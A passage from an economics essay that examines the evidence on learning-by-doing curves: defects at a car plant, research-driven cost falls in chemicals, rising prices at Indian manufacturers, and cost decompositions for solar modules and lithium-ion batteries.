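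Tweaking depends partly on repetition. With more than 20 heats a day, the shop had about 7,000 chances a year to try a different load of scrap or a longer arc, and a shop that produced less would have had fewer. But a crew that loaded the furnace the same way 7,000 times would have added just as much to cumulative output and learned much less about loading it.

### A car plant's first year with a new model

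Levitt and colleagues studied a quicker improvement at an American carmaker's assembly plant, using records of almost every car it built in one model year. The plant had just begun to make a redesigned car on a rearranged line, where teams shared tasks that individuals had done alone. Its layout and tooling then stayed essentially the same for the year. The plant's computer system recorded problems at several hundred points on the line, and the researchers measured improvement by the number of defects per car.

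In mid-August the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. The eight-week fall is about 70 per cent, although the working paper's introduction gives it as more than 80. Inspectors also examined 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day, and the average fault score fell by about 70 per cent in the first eight to ten weeks, so the improvement was not just a result of workers reporting fewer problems. The most serious faults declined fastest.

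Levitt and colleagues then compared the effects of experience and time by estimating how defects fell with cumulative output, first without a time trend in the equation and then with one.

| Data | Exponent without a trend | Exponent with a trend | Fall in defects per doubling, with a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.28 | 0.33 | 20% |
| Daily | 0.30 | 0.36 | 22% |

In most of the earlier cases, adding a time trend reduced the estimated effect of experience. At the car plant it slightly increased the estimate, because the trend itself was towards more defects, by about 0.7 per cent a week in the weekly data. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the plant may have been forgetting some of what it had learned. They estimate the loss at 3 to 7 per cent of accumulated experience a week, but their forgetting equation fits the data about as well as the simple trend does.

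They could separate experience from the calendar more easily than Nordhaus could because output did not grow at a steady rate. Cumulative output rose a hundredfold in the first eight weeks and much more slowly afterwards. Defects also fell steeply and then levelled off, a pattern that a constant weekly rate of improvement cannot produce.

This is good evidence against a constant rate of improvement, but weaker evidence against other effects of time. Suppose a carmaker sends extra engineers to every launch, and they fix the worst problems first and leave after two months. Defects would fall quickly and then slowly, regardless of how many cars the plant built. Mishina had tested a curve of this shape at Boeing, but Levitt and colleagues report results only for a linear time trend.

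Managers may also have waited for defects to fall before speeding up production, which would be reverse causality. To check, Levitt and colleagues used each shift's cumulative output as an instrument for the other's and found similar exponents. That helps if managers moved production between shifts, but not if they sped up both shifts together as quality improved. In a footnote, they add that a firm may sensibly spend much of its time solving problems when a product is new and move towards production later. The problem-solving would then improve quality, and the link between quality and cumulative output would be incidental.

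### When a new crew took over the line

Seven weeks after the launch, the plant added a second shift, whose workers had spent the previous week watching the first shift at their stations. The second shift's defect rate was slightly below the first shift's from the start, and over the year it averaged 5 to 10 per cent lower. If the improvement had been in the first crew's skills and habits, the new crew should have started with many more defects and repeated much of the same learning.

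Levitt and colleagues conclude that most of what the plant had learned was in its equipment and organisation rather than in individual workers. The second crew might have picked up some tricks during its week of watching the first, but that would not explain why it did better than the people it had watched. Greater effort is also unlikely to explain the early fall in defects, because the second crew would have had to start out working as hard as the first was working after seven weeks.

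The new shift also shows how counting the wrong cumulative output can mislead. The second shift inherited improvements that the plant made while only the first shift was working. In the second shift's first weeks, its own cumulative output grew very fast while its defects stayed flat, so it seemed to learn little. Using only that shift's output, Levitt and colleagues got an exponent of 0.15 from weekly data and 0.03 from daily data.

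Other records support the idea that the knowledge was not mainly in the workers. The worst fifth of stations produced more than 80 per cent of the defects. In a given week, nearly two thirds of the stations in the first shift's worst fifth were also in the second shift's worst fifth, although different people worked there. Poor parts or a badly designed task could cause this pattern.

Defects rose when more workers in a department were absent, but holding absences at a low level all year would have cut average defects by only about 1 per cent. This is weak evidence about effort, since a worker who turns up may still work slowly or carelessly.

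New models had a much larger effect than new workers. In mid-December the plant began building a second model on the same platform, with a similar frame and engine. The new model started with far more defects than the existing one and took four weeks to catch up. A third model arrived in March and never caught up. Over the last 12 weeks of the year it had about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for the other two. Defects on the original model also rose by almost 30 per cent when the third model launched.

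Much of the plant's experience was therefore specific to a product. A forecaster who applied a single exponent to the total number of cars built would have predicted slightly fewer defects in March, but the new model raised them.

### Repetition and deliberate change

Each team at the car plant had a whiteboard where workers wrote down problems with their tasks. About every two weeks, managers came round and fixed the ones they could at reasonable cost. A new crew could start so well plausibly because it took over tasks that managers had already improved. Levitt and colleagues conclude that production experience gives managers an opportunity to make gains, rather than causing the gains itself.

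Building cars still contributed to the fall in defects, since workers could report that a bolt was hard to reach only after someone had tried to reach it. The plant resembles the invented one whose managers learned from each jam which machine to buy, except that its managers adjusted the process instead. Its exponent combines the effect of building more cars with the effect of a management system that acted on what workers found. Another plant with the same output but no whiteboards might have a much smaller exponent. The study also doesn't count the hours that managers and engineers spent on the fixes, so the fall in defects doesn't measure how much cheaper the cars became to build.

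Studies of other sites with little new equipment also point to deliberate changes. Hendel and Spiegel cite work by Das and colleagues on India's largest rail mill, where output per shift rose by 28 per cent between 2000 and 2003. Over half the increase was attributed to training in how to avoid mistakes and breakdowns. Formal training costs money and does not follow automatically from making more rails. At London's Heathrow airport, the capacity of the existing runways grew by 14 per cent in the 1990s, although experts had thought no increase was possible. Tether and Metcalfe (2003), in *Horndal at Heathrow?*, emphasise new procedures and co-operation between teams at Europe's busiest airports, where airlines wanted more slots than were available. As in Ilzetzki's aircraft plants, the shortage of capacity may have given people a strong reason to look for improvements.

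Earlier investment can also matter when equipment is fixed. The car plant had built its previous model for more than six years, and in the final year defects were low and changed only slightly. A learning curve would predict this, since a seventh year at steady output adds only a sixth to cumulative output and, with an exponent of 0.3, lowers defects by less than 5 per cent. The rapid gains came after the company had redesigned the car and invested heavily in the line, which created new problems to solve. An analyst who starts the data just after such an investment can leave capital out of the equation, but the resulting exponent describes how fast a plant improves with new equipment. It may be a poor guide to how much the same plant would gain by producing more with equipment it has used for years.

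## Chemicals: research, plant size and expected output

At a single steelworks or car plant, output, time and the managers' plans all move together, so their effects on cost are hard to separate. Chemical companies make hundreds of products whose sales grow at very different rates, so economists can check whether the faster-growing products also got cheaper faster. Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, studied 37 chemical products this way, and his results became some of the main evidence that learning is the cause of falling costs.

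### Thirty-seven products against the calendar

Suppose that the cumulative output of one chemical grows by 15 per cent a year and that of another by 5 per cent. If costs fall because of outside progress that is equally fast for all products, both chemicals' costs should fall at the same rate. If they fall because of experience, the first chemical's cost should fall about three times as fast. A study of many products can therefore separate the effect of experience from that of time even when each product's cumulative output grows at a steady rate, which a study of one product cannot do.

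Lieberman found a strong and consistent learning effect that depended on the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment rather than on calendar time. Economies of scale were statistically significant but small compared with learning.

The small scale effect is consistent with Hirschmann's rule for process plants, which implies that doubling capacity cuts construction cost per unit of capacity by 19 per cent. Construction is only part of the cost of a chemical. If it makes up a quarter of the total and nothing else changes, doubling plant size lowers the full cost by only about 5 per cent.

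Cumulative investment is harder to interpret. Arrow used it as his measure of experience, so in his terms Lieberman's result is evidence of learning. But it also measures spending on new plants, which may have better reactors and controls regardless of what anyone learned from running the old ones. A growing industry has to build plants to produce more, so output and investment accumulate together, as they did at the Calship yard. Lieberman's comparison is good evidence against a uniform time trend, but it does not establish that operating experience rather than newer equipment lowered the cost.

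Lieberman also studied prices and found that market concentration strongly influenced how flexible they were. Some of the price changes may therefore reflect profit margins, as with Henderson's gas ranges.

Differences in research spending and capital intensity helped explain why some products had steeper curves than others. Research may help a firm use its experience, for example when chemists work out why one batch in ten fails. Alternatively, research may cut costs by itself, with the regression attributing the gain to output. Industry totals are little help in distinguishing these explanations because they do not show why firms started research projects.

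### Why one company's costs fell

In *What's Experience Got to Do With It*, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) studied 221 specialty chemicals made by one Fortune 500 company. Specialty chemicals are made for particular uses rather than sold in bulk as commodities. They fitted a conventional learning curve to each product, then used the company's detailed cost and research records, and what its staff told them, to explain why some costs had fallen so much more than others.

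The products with the strongest relation between cost and experience were those the company had chosen for specific initiatives, especially process research. Such research looks for cheaper ways to make an existing product, such as a catalyst that wastes less raw material or a process with fewer steps. Production experience had not generally prompted the research or supplied its ideas.

How to read the curve depends on what prompted the research. If operators had noticed that a reactor kept clogging and asked the laboratory for help, the savings would be attributable to experience, as in the second invented plant. Sinclair and colleagues describe a case closer to the plant where no learning took place.

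Their conclusion depends on how accurately records and memories show where ideas came from. A chemist reporting on a successful project may leave out the operator's remark that started it. Managers may also have chosen to research the products whose costs were easiest to cut, in which case the same research would have cut costs less on other products. The word "generally" also allows for exceptions. Still, this evidence is much more direct than the usual regression residual labeled "learning".

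### From past output to research

Sinclair and colleagues found that research was connected to cumulative output through the company's expectations, so it could bias the learning curve even if experience did not guide it. The company expected products that had sold in large quantities to continue doing so, and the more it expected to sell, the more a cost reduction would be worth.

The reasoning follows from the economics of a research project, which costs about the same whether the company makes ten tons of a chemical or a thousand. Ignoring interest, a project is worthwhile if

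project cost < saving per unit × expected future output

A hypothetical company makes two products, A and B, which both initially cost $10 a kilogram to make. It makes 100 tons of A and 10 tons of B a year, and expects those rates to continue. A research project on either product costs $200,000 and lowers that product's unit cost by 10 per cent. The company counts savings over five years.

Nobody in this example learns anything from making A or B. The first research project would save $1 a kilogram on either product. That comes to $500,000 on A's 500 tons, so the company goes ahead, but only $50,000 on B's 50 tons, so it turns that project down. The laboratory completes further worthwhile projects on A in years 2, 4 and 8, with the gaps widening because good ideas get harder to find.

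| End of year | Cumulative output of A (tons) | Cost of A per kg | Cumulative output of B (tons) | Cost of B per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $10.00 | 10 | $10.00 |
| 2 | 200 | $9.00 | 20 | $10.00 |
| 4 | 400 | $8.10 | 40 | $10.00 |
| 8 | 800 | $7.29 | 80 | $10.00 |

Plotting product A gives a perfect learning curve with a learning rate of 10 per cent, while product B's curve is flat over the same number of doublings. Comparing the two products in year 8 also gives a false learning rate, of 9 per cent (an exponent of 0.14), because A has ten times B's cumulative output and costs 27 per cent less.

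This confound can arise even if demand does not respond to price, unlike the one in which a lower price attracts buyers. Sales of A and B are the same every year, and the company uses past output in its decision only to predict future output.

News about customers can change the company's expected output without changing its past output. If B's main buyer signs a contract in year 2 for 100 tons a year, research on B becomes worthwhile, although the company has made only 20 tons. If A's main buyer closes down, the research on A stops, although the company has more experience with A than ever. An analyst who has the company's sales forecasts and their dates could use such changes to test whether cost follows expected or past output.

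A government deciding whether to subsidise production would also get different results. Suppose it buys an extra 80 tons of B once, in year 9. This doubles B's cumulative output, and the comparison between products predicts a 9 per cent fall in cost. But even with the extra order, the company expects to make only 130 tons over the next five years, and a project needs 200 tons to break even, so the cost stays at $10. A guarantee to buy 100 tons a year for five years could lower the cost before the company had made much of the extra output, because the prospect of those sales would make the project worthwhile.

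### A second look at the chemical industry data

Expected output could also produce Lieberman's result. In the earlier example, cumulative output of the two chemicals grows by 15 and 5 per cent a year. Their makers might do more research on the faster-growing one because they expect larger sales. If research lowers that chemical's cost by 3 per cent a year and the other's by 1 per cent, a regression of cost on cumulative output and calendar time gives an exponent of 0.2 and a time trend of exactly zero. Cumulative output then appears to explain the whole decline, although research caused it.

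Sinclair and colleagues studied the products of a single firm, whereas Lieberman's curves describe whole industries, so their study does not establish that this happened to his 37 products. But their example shows that research need not proceed at the same rate for every product, which removes the main reason for treating cumulative output's better fit than calendar time as proof of learning.

The same difficulty affects studies that use wartime orders to avoid reverse causality. A large order raises expected output and, later, cumulative output, and manufacturers can act on the order immediately. Calship, for instance, got new capital along with its new contracts. An instrument that shifts demand normally shifts both kinds of output, so it cannot separate their effects.

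Ford's armoured car is better evidence for the effect of experience. Labour hours per car kept falling after production peaked, when managers would have had less and less reason to start new cost-saving projects. Some earlier projects might have taken effect only then, but expected output alone can't easily explain the continued fall.

### When a better product hides the learning

In the cases above, research makes the learning curve look too steep. It can also make the curve look too shallow, or even slope upwards, if a firm uses research to improve the product instead of cutting its cost. Dosi, Grazzi and Mathew (2017), in *The cost-quantity relations and the diverse patterns of “learning by doing”*, found many upward-sloping curves in data on Indian manufacturers from 1988 to 2012.

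Indian law required companies to disclose the quantity and revenue of each product they sold, so Dosi and colleagues could calculate prices for 2,281 products. They dropped 343 that were already present in the first year of the data, because firms' earlier output was unknown. For each remaining product, they related a firm's price to its own cumulative output. The table gives some of their results as experience exponents, so a negative number means price rose with cumulative output.

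| Product | Fitted exponent | Price change per doubling of cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machines | 0.39 | −23% |
| Refrigerators | 0.22 | −14% |
| Passenger cars | 0.17 | −11% |
| Detergents | 0.09 | −6% |
| Helmets | −0.11 | +8% |
| Watches and watch components | −0.17 | +12% |
| Generators | −0.43 | +35% |
| Material handling equipment | −0.60 | +52% |

Generator makers are unlikely to get worse at their work as they build more generators. Dosi and colleagues conjecture that firms instead moved to better products. A firm may become more efficient at making one model, replace it with a better, more expensive one, and become more efficient at making that too. If the data record both models as "generators", the average price rises. One firm's price for "CD/DVD" jumped in 2000, probably because the firm had switched from CDs to DVDs.

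The size of the hidden effect depends on how fast quality improves. Suppose experience cuts the cost of a given generator by 20 per cent per doubling, while the firm moves to models that would cost 25 per cent more to make at the same level of skill. The recorded cost then does not change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). For it to rise by 35 per cent, as in the table, the models would have to become about 69 per cent more costly to make at the same level of skill with each doubling. That is a large increase, so quality may not be the whole explanation.

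Some support comes from the kinds of firm involved. Rising curves were more common among makers of industrial machinery and instruments and in science-based industries such as pharmaceuticals and electronics, where firms often introduce new products. Falling curves were more common in traditional industries such as textiles and in large-scale production such as car making. In all four groups, curves fell less or rose more at firms that had spent more on research. In every group except the science-based one, curves fell faster at firms that had invested more in capital.

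These associations are weak. Among the machinery and instrument makers, twice as much accumulated research spending was associated with a change of only about 0.03 in the exponent. Research, investment and the other variables in the equation together explained between 5 and 18 per cent of the variation in the exponent within each group. Dosi and colleagues had no direct measure of quality and call their evidence circumstantial.

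Their treatment of prices could also create some of the rising curves. They adjusted each price for inflation with an index for its own industry. If every generator maker learns at the same rate, the index falls along with their prices, and the adjusted price stays flat. If one firm's price falls more slowly than the industry's, its adjusted price rises. This method removes much of the learning that firms in an industry share, which a general price index would have left in.

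Dosi and colleagues checked whether prices are a fair substitute for costs. Among 1,620 firms with a single product, a 1 per cent increase in unit cost went with an increase of 0.95 to 0.99 per cent in price. This suggests that changes in profit margins do little to distort the comparison, but the evidence is weaker if unit cost and price were both calculated by dividing by the same recorded quantity, because an error in that quantity would move both together. The effects of experience and time also cannot be separated in these data, because cumulative output grew exponentially for every product.

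The Indian results are compatible with those from the specialty chemicals company. Process research lowers the cost of an unchanged product, but much of the Indian firms' research probably went into new or better products. An analyst who knows only a firm's total research budget cannot tell in advance whether leaving it out makes the experience exponent too high or too low.

### How far the chemical results apply elsewhere

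All 221 specialty chemicals came from one company, with one management and one way of choosing research projects. The sample therefore offers many examples of how that company decided what to work on, but no comparison with other companies. A rival that chose projects from its operators' suggestions might have had equally steep learning curves for a different reason.

Chemical production also lends itself to improvement by specialists. *Innovation in the Chemical Processing Industries* describes how laboratory work on molecules matters most in the early stages of a new polymer, while chemical engineering becomes more important when a firm moves to full-scale production. A chemist can find a better catalyst without ever having run the plant, whereas someone who wants to fit aircraft wings faster has more to gain from watching people fit them.

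Evidence from other industries supports part of the argument. In semiconductors, costs depend heavily on yield, the share of chips that work. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that the learning curve came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and was not incidental to volume. *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories* (Lapré and Van Wassenhove) studied a production line that a firm had set up for scientific experiments, which led to very large productivity gains. Dosi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Funk and Magee of technologies that improved through research before anyone produced them commercially, when cumulative output was still zero.

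Thompson (2010) concludes in *Learning by Doing*, a review of the field, that long periods of productivity growth generally involve something other than passive learning. Passive learning is improvement that comes from production without deliberate effort to improve.

But deliberate improvement can still depend on production. Hatch and Mowery found that some of what engineers learned while developing a chip process was specific to the place where they developed it, so the firm effectively lost that knowledge when it moved the process. At the car plant Levitt and colleagues studied, managers relied on workers' reports. These studies do not confirm Sinclair and colleagues' more unusual claim that production mostly did not inform the chemical company's research. Testing that claim elsewhere would require a list of the projects that cut costs and the reason each one began, which the chemical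 company's records provided.

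## Solar modules and batteries: plant scale and input prices

Sinclair and colleagues needed a company's private records to find out why its chemicals had become cheaper. Solar modules are easier to study from outside because published sources report how much silicon a module uses, how much of the sunlight it converts to electricity and how large the factories are. Researchers can use these figures to calculate how much a change in each should have reduced costs.

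Energy forecasters rely on the solar curve because it covers a long period and is unusually regular. According to Reichelstein and Sahoo (2016), module prices from 1979 to 2010 closely followed a curve with a learning rate of 20 per cent. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, report that no other energy technology has become cheaper so quickly. A government that subsidises panels to make them cheaper also needs to know whether, and by how much, extra production lowers their price.

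*Drivers of cost reduction in solar photovoltaics* (Pillai, 2015) plots module prices up to 2012 against both cumulative and annual output. Prices fell by 21.5 per cent for each doubling of cumulative output and by 21 per cent for each doubling of annual output. Analysts usually read the first figure as learning and the second as economies of scale, but both describe the same fall in price, so the straight line is little help in separating the two effects.

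### Taking the cost of a module apart

*Beyond the learning curve* (Nemet, 2006) was an early attempt to explain the fall in solar module costs by its physical causes. Nemet calculated how much each change in the modules and their factories between the 1970s and the early 2000s should have lowered the cost per watt of generating capacity. For example, if a module converts 16 per cent of the light into electricity instead of 8, the same glass, silicon and labour provide twice as many watts, so the cost per watt halves.

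Kavlak and colleagues report that Nemet's method attributes 46 per cent of the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2001 to larger plants and 12 per cent to cheaper silicon. Larger wafers (the thin slices of silicon that become cells) and lower silicon use contributed 3 per cent each, and higher yield (the share of production good enough to sell) contributed 2 per cent. Most of the remaining third or so came from higher efficiency, the share of light that a module converts to electricity.

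Experience is not listed as a separate factor because it can lower cost only through one of the listed factors. For example, a worker who learns to handle cells gently breaks fewer of them, and the saving is counted under yield. Nemet (2007), in *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions in a Carbon-free Energy Technology?*, concluded that learning from experience only weakly explained the changes in plant size, efficiency and silicon cost, the three factors that mattered most.

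Kavlak and colleagues repeated the exercise with a fuller model and extended it to 2012. In outline, their equation is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

The top line is the cost of making one module. Plant costs are electricity, labour, maintenance and depreciation. The model assumes that plant costs per module vary with plant size to the power −0.27, so doubling a plant's size cuts them by 17 per cent.

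When several things change at once, their separate savings do not add up to the total. Suppose that efficiency doubles and the price of silicon halves, so that silicon costs $2 per watt instead of $8. Whichever change the analyst counts first appears to save $4, and the other only $2. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by dividing the saving on a logarithmic scale, which gives each change $3. For each component of cost, the contribution of a factor is

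(final cost − initial cost) / (log final cost − log initial cost) × change in the log of the factor's effect

From 1980 to 2001, the first part of this formula comes to $3.48 for silicon, $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant costs, or about $12.33 in all. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent, a logarithmic change of 0.486. Multiplying $12.33 by 0.486 gives a saving of about $6 per watt, out of a total fall from $29.07 to $4.08 per watt (in 2015 dollars).

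| Source of lower cost | Nemet, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 1980–2001 | Kavlak and colleagues, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger plants | 46% | 8% | 36% |
| Higher efficiency | at most 34% | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper silicon | 12% | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per module | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| Higher yield | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | not included | 22% | 14% |
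| Other changes in plant costs | not included | −5% | 4% |

The two studies disagree most about plant size, although they cover the same years. Nemet let every part of the cost fall as plants grew. Kavlak and colleagues let plant size affect only non-material costs, which were 31 per cent of the total in 1980 and 57 per cent in 2001. They also counted a plant's output in modules instead of watts. A typical plant's annual output grew from 1 to 13.3 megawatts, but each module had become nearly three times as powerful, so the number of modules grew less than fivefold. Measuring output in watts counts that extra power twice, once as efficiency or wafer size and again as scale.

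Their correction is sensible, but the figures for plant size depend on an assumed exponent. Kavlak and colleagues took the exponent, 0.27, from a 1997 comparison of plants of two sizes, then applied it to plants that had grown to 1,000 megawatts by 2012. If the savings from larger plants had begun to shrink before then, the 36 per cent figure for plant size is too high.

### Which improvements count as learning

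Kavlak and colleagues sorted the improvements by origin to compare their results with the usual explanations. Research covers anything that needed a laboratory or experimental production line, and learning by doing covers small improvements from repeating routine production. On these definitions, research accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent. Most of the rest is cheaper silicon before 2001, which they credit to the semiconductor industry.

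The 7 per cent for learning is the contribution of yield. Kavlak and colleagues assigned larger wafers and lower silicon use entirely to research, though they accept that factory experience may have contributed to both. If both were assigned entirely to learning instead, its share would rise to about a third. The breakdown into physical causes is therefore much more certain than the division between research and learning, which depends on a judgement about where each improvement came from. The definition of learning is also narrow. The melt shop that Hendel and Spiegel studied deliberately experimented with a heavier load of scrap, and it is hard to say whether that would count as routine production.

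The shares for the whole period also give little weight to recent years, because $25 of the $28 per watt fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 came before 2001. A learning curve uses percentage changes, which give the later period much more weight. The later fall, from $4.08 to $1.08, is about 40 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the two periods by their logarithmic falls raises the share of plant size from 11 per cent to about 19 per cent.

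### The silicon shortage

Solar cells are made from polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon that chip makers also use. Until the mid-2000s, solar manufacturers relied mainly on wafers that chip makers had rejected. Around 2006, the solar industry's demand for polysilicon overtook the chip industry's. Polysilicon was scarce between 2005 and 2008, and its price surged. Among the manufacturers Pillai studied, the average cost rose from $3.10 per watt in 2006 to $3.50 in 2008, while their combined shipments more than quadrupled.

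A simple learning curve cannot account for a rise in cost while output grows. Yu, van Sark and Alsema (2011), in *Unraveling the photovoltaic technology learning curve by incorporation of input price changes*, pointed out that module prices had at times levelled off while cumulative capacity kept growing, which is usually taken to mean that technological progress has stopped. They added input prices and scale to the equation and found that it should include both, and that learning was continuing.

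The next table shows how this can happen. The amounts of silicon per watt are close to those Pillai reports for 2006, 2008 and 2012, but the silicon prices are hypothetical. All other costs fall by exactly 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output.

| Cumulative output | Silicon per watt | Silicon price per kg | Silicon cost per watt | Other costs per watt | Total per watt | Total if silicon had stayed at $50 |
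|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 g | $50 | $0.45 | $2.00 | $2.45 | $2.45 |
| 200 | 7 g | $200 | $1.40 | $1.60 | $3.00 | $1.95 |
| 400 | 5 g | $25 | $0.13 | $1.28 | $1.41 | $1.53 |

Total cost rises by 22 per cent over the first doubling and falls by 53 per cent over the second. An analyst with data only up to the peak of the shortage would conclude that experience makes panels more expensive, and one with data only from the peak onward would report a learning rate of 53 per cent. Excluding the cost of silicon gives a learning rate of 20 per cent for both doublings, but it also leaves out the saving from using less silicon, which is a real improvement. The last column includes that saving but holds the price of silicon constant, which gives learning rates of 20 and 22 per cent.

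In Kavlak and colleagues' data, cost per watt excluding silicon fell from $18.18 in 1980 to $3.52 in 2001. Subtracting silicon lowers the experience exponent for this period by about a sixth, however many times cumulative output doubled, so a learning rate of 20 per cent would become 17 per cent. Between 2001 and 2012 the subtraction makes almost no difference, because both years lie outside the silicon shortage. Polysilicon cost $36 a kilogram in 2001 and $26 in 2012.

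Pillai's data begin in 2005, when silicon was already scarce, and end in 2012, when it was cheap. He attributes a third of the annual fall in cost to the price of silicon. Kavlak and colleagues attribute 3 per cent of the fall between 2001 and 2012 to the same cause. The two results are compatible, since they differ mostly because of the choice of starting year.

Solar manufacturers helped cause the silicon shortage, because their growth used up the supply. Silicon producers then built much larger capacity to serve them. More demand for panels therefore raised the price of silicon for a few years and later helped to lower it. An analyst who treats the price as independent of output removes both effects.

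### Adding prices and scale to the regression

Pillai collected costs from the annual reports of 15 manufacturers. When he related cost to one variable at a time, nearly every variable seemed to explain the decline. Cost fell by 21 per cent a year, by 19 per cent with each doubling of the industry's cumulative output, and by 22 per cent with each doubling of plant size.

He then put these variables into one equation with the price of silicon, the silicon used per watt, efficiency, the industry's annual investment and whether the manufacturer was Chinese. Time, cumulative output and plant size were no longer statistically significant. Costs fell by an average of 20.9 per cent a year. He attributed 7.0 percentage points of this to cheaper silicon, 5.3 to industry investment, 5.0 to lower silicon use and 2.1 to efficiency, which left 1.5 points unexplained.

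Investment by the whole industry lowered cost, but investment by a single firm did not. Pillai attributes this to equipment makers charging less per unit when they sell more. In his data, when manufacturers bought twice as much capacity in a year, their spending rose by only 66 per cent, so each unit of capacity cost 17 per cent less. This would be an economy of scale at the suppliers, so measures of a solar manufacturer's own plant would not capture it.

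The result for cumulative output is weaker than it looks. In the full equation, cost rises with cumulative output (the exponent is −0.36) and falls by roughly a quarter each year for other reasons. Nordhaus got offsetting estimates of this kind from American industry data, probably for the same reason. Pillai's roughly 100 observations cover only eight years, and in any year the date, industry output, industry investment and the price of silicon are the same for every manufacturer. Even if his margin of error is right, the data are compatible with a learning rate of up to about 10 per cent. He got similar results using each firm's own cumulative output, and these are better evidence for his conclusion because that output differs between firms.

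Some of the control variables may themselves result from learning. If a crew finds out how to saw thinner wafers without breaking them, the firm uses less silicon per watt, and the regression attributes the lower cost to silicon use. The same problem arose in the hypothetical plant whose managers learned which machines to buy. So Pillai's equation tests whether experience lowered cost other than through silicon use and efficiency.

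Pillai's estimate of the effect of plant size conflicts with the engineering model. He found an exponent of 0.02, with a standard error of 0.03, while the average plant in his sample grew from 52 to 1,115 megawatts. Kavlak and colleagues' exponent of 0.27 applies only to plant costs, but it would still amount to roughly 0.1 to 0.15 across the whole cost of a module. Pillai suggests that plants gained more from growing when they were small, which would help explain why Nemet found such a large effect in earlier decades. It would also mean that the engineering model overestimates how much plant size reduced costs after 2001.

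A change in the mix of manufacturers also contributed. Chinese firms' costs were about 22 per cent lower than those of other firms after allowing for the technical differences. Pillai cites American studies that point to government subsidies, cheap land and a dense network of suppliers as reasons. Chinese firms made 32 per cent of the sample's panels in 2005 and 82 per cent in 2012. With a constant cost gap of 22 per cent, this shift would have cut the average cost of a panel by 12 per cent even if no firm had improved.

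Towards the end of the period, prices fell faster than costs. The manufacturers' average gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, dropped from 22 per cent in 2010 to 2 per cent in 2012. Their costs halved over those two years, so with these margins the price would have fallen by about 60 per cent. A curve fitted to prices in these years would be too steep, as in Henderson's examples.

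### Batteries for electric cars

Lithium-ion battery prices have fallen even faster than solar module prices. According to IntelliNews' *Battery costs have declined by 99% in the last three decades* (2026), battery cells cost about $9,200 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 1991 and $78 in 2024. The article attributes the decline to a learning curve, in which thousands of small improvements accompany growing production.

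Experience plausibly matters a good deal in a battery factory, where tiny impurities can ruin a cell and engineers have to adjust hundreds of settings. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) cites the Nevada plant run by Tesla and Panasonic, which at first scrapped 80 to 90 per cent of its production and took years to get down to 15 per cent. A plant that scraps 85 per cent of its cells uses the materials for almost seven to make one good one, compared with about 1.2 when it scraps 15 per cent.

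Battery makers have also shifted towards lithium iron phosphate cells, which need no costly nickel or cobalt. These cells grew from 6 per cent of the world market in 2020 to 40 per cent in 2023. Such a shift lowers the average cost of a battery even if no factory gets better at making any type of cell.

Barwick and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of experience on battery costs, using data on electric cars sold in 13 countries from 2013 to 2020, which covered about 95 per cent of world sales. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the researchers estimated them from car prices. They measured how strongly buyers respond to price, used this to infer the profit margins of car makers and battery suppliers, and treated the rest of the price as cost. They then controlled for battery chemistry, input costs, plant capacity, general technological progress and the car makers' experience of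 assembling electric cars.

Reverse causality is also a problem, because low-cost suppliers tend to sell more batteries. Barwick and colleagues addressed it with two instrumental variables. One was each supplier's exposure to subsidies for car buyers, which varied between countries and models. The other was a Chinese policy from 2016 to 2019 that limited subsidies to cars with batteries from approved, domestic suppliers.

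The remaining learning rate was 7.5 per cent. Experience in making batteries accounted for 35.5 per cent of the fall in their cost over the period, and general technological progress for 39.9 per cent. The other quarter came from chemistry, input costs, plant capacity and experience in car assembly. On average, a battery made by another firm added only 4.4 per cent as much to a supplier's experience as one it made itself, and this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The leading suppliers therefore learned mainly from their own production. By the same estimate, smaller suppliers, which had made few batteries themselves, got 56 per cent of their learning from other firms.

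Barwick and colleagues revised their estimate of the learning rate between versions of the study. It was 8.6 per cent in the summary for a November 2024 seminar (Kwon, Barwick and colleagues, 2024), 7.5 per cent in the January 2025 paper, and 9.2 per cent in the abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website. Over ten doublings of cumulative output, a rate of 7.5 per cent would reduce cost to 46 per cent of its starting level, and a rate of 9.2 per cent would reduce it to 38 per cent. The difference is a reasonable guide to how much the result depends on modelling choices, since nobody outside the firms can check the inferred costs directly.

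Even the highest of these rates is far too low to explain the decline from $9,200 to $78. At 9.2 per cent per doubling, a decline that large would take about 49 doublings, so cumulative output would have to grow more than 500 trillion-fold. Unless experience mattered much more in the early years, most of the fall since 1991 must have had other causes.

The subsidies used as an instrument may have worked through channels other than experience. As with the specialty chemicals, a supplier whose customers are about to receive subsidies expects to sell more, so it has more reason to pay for research. Controlling for general technological progress removes the effect of improvements that all suppliers share, but it may miss research that such a supplier does on its own. The estimate would then count some of the effect of that research as learning. The same could happen if Chinese authorities gave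 approved suppliers other kinds of help.

### What a subsidy buys

A supporter of solar subsidies could accept all these corrections and still use something close to the original curve. If subsidies created the demand that led manufacturers to build larger plants and do more research, they also caused the resulting savings. For the government's purposes, it hardly matters if little of the savings came from workers' learning.

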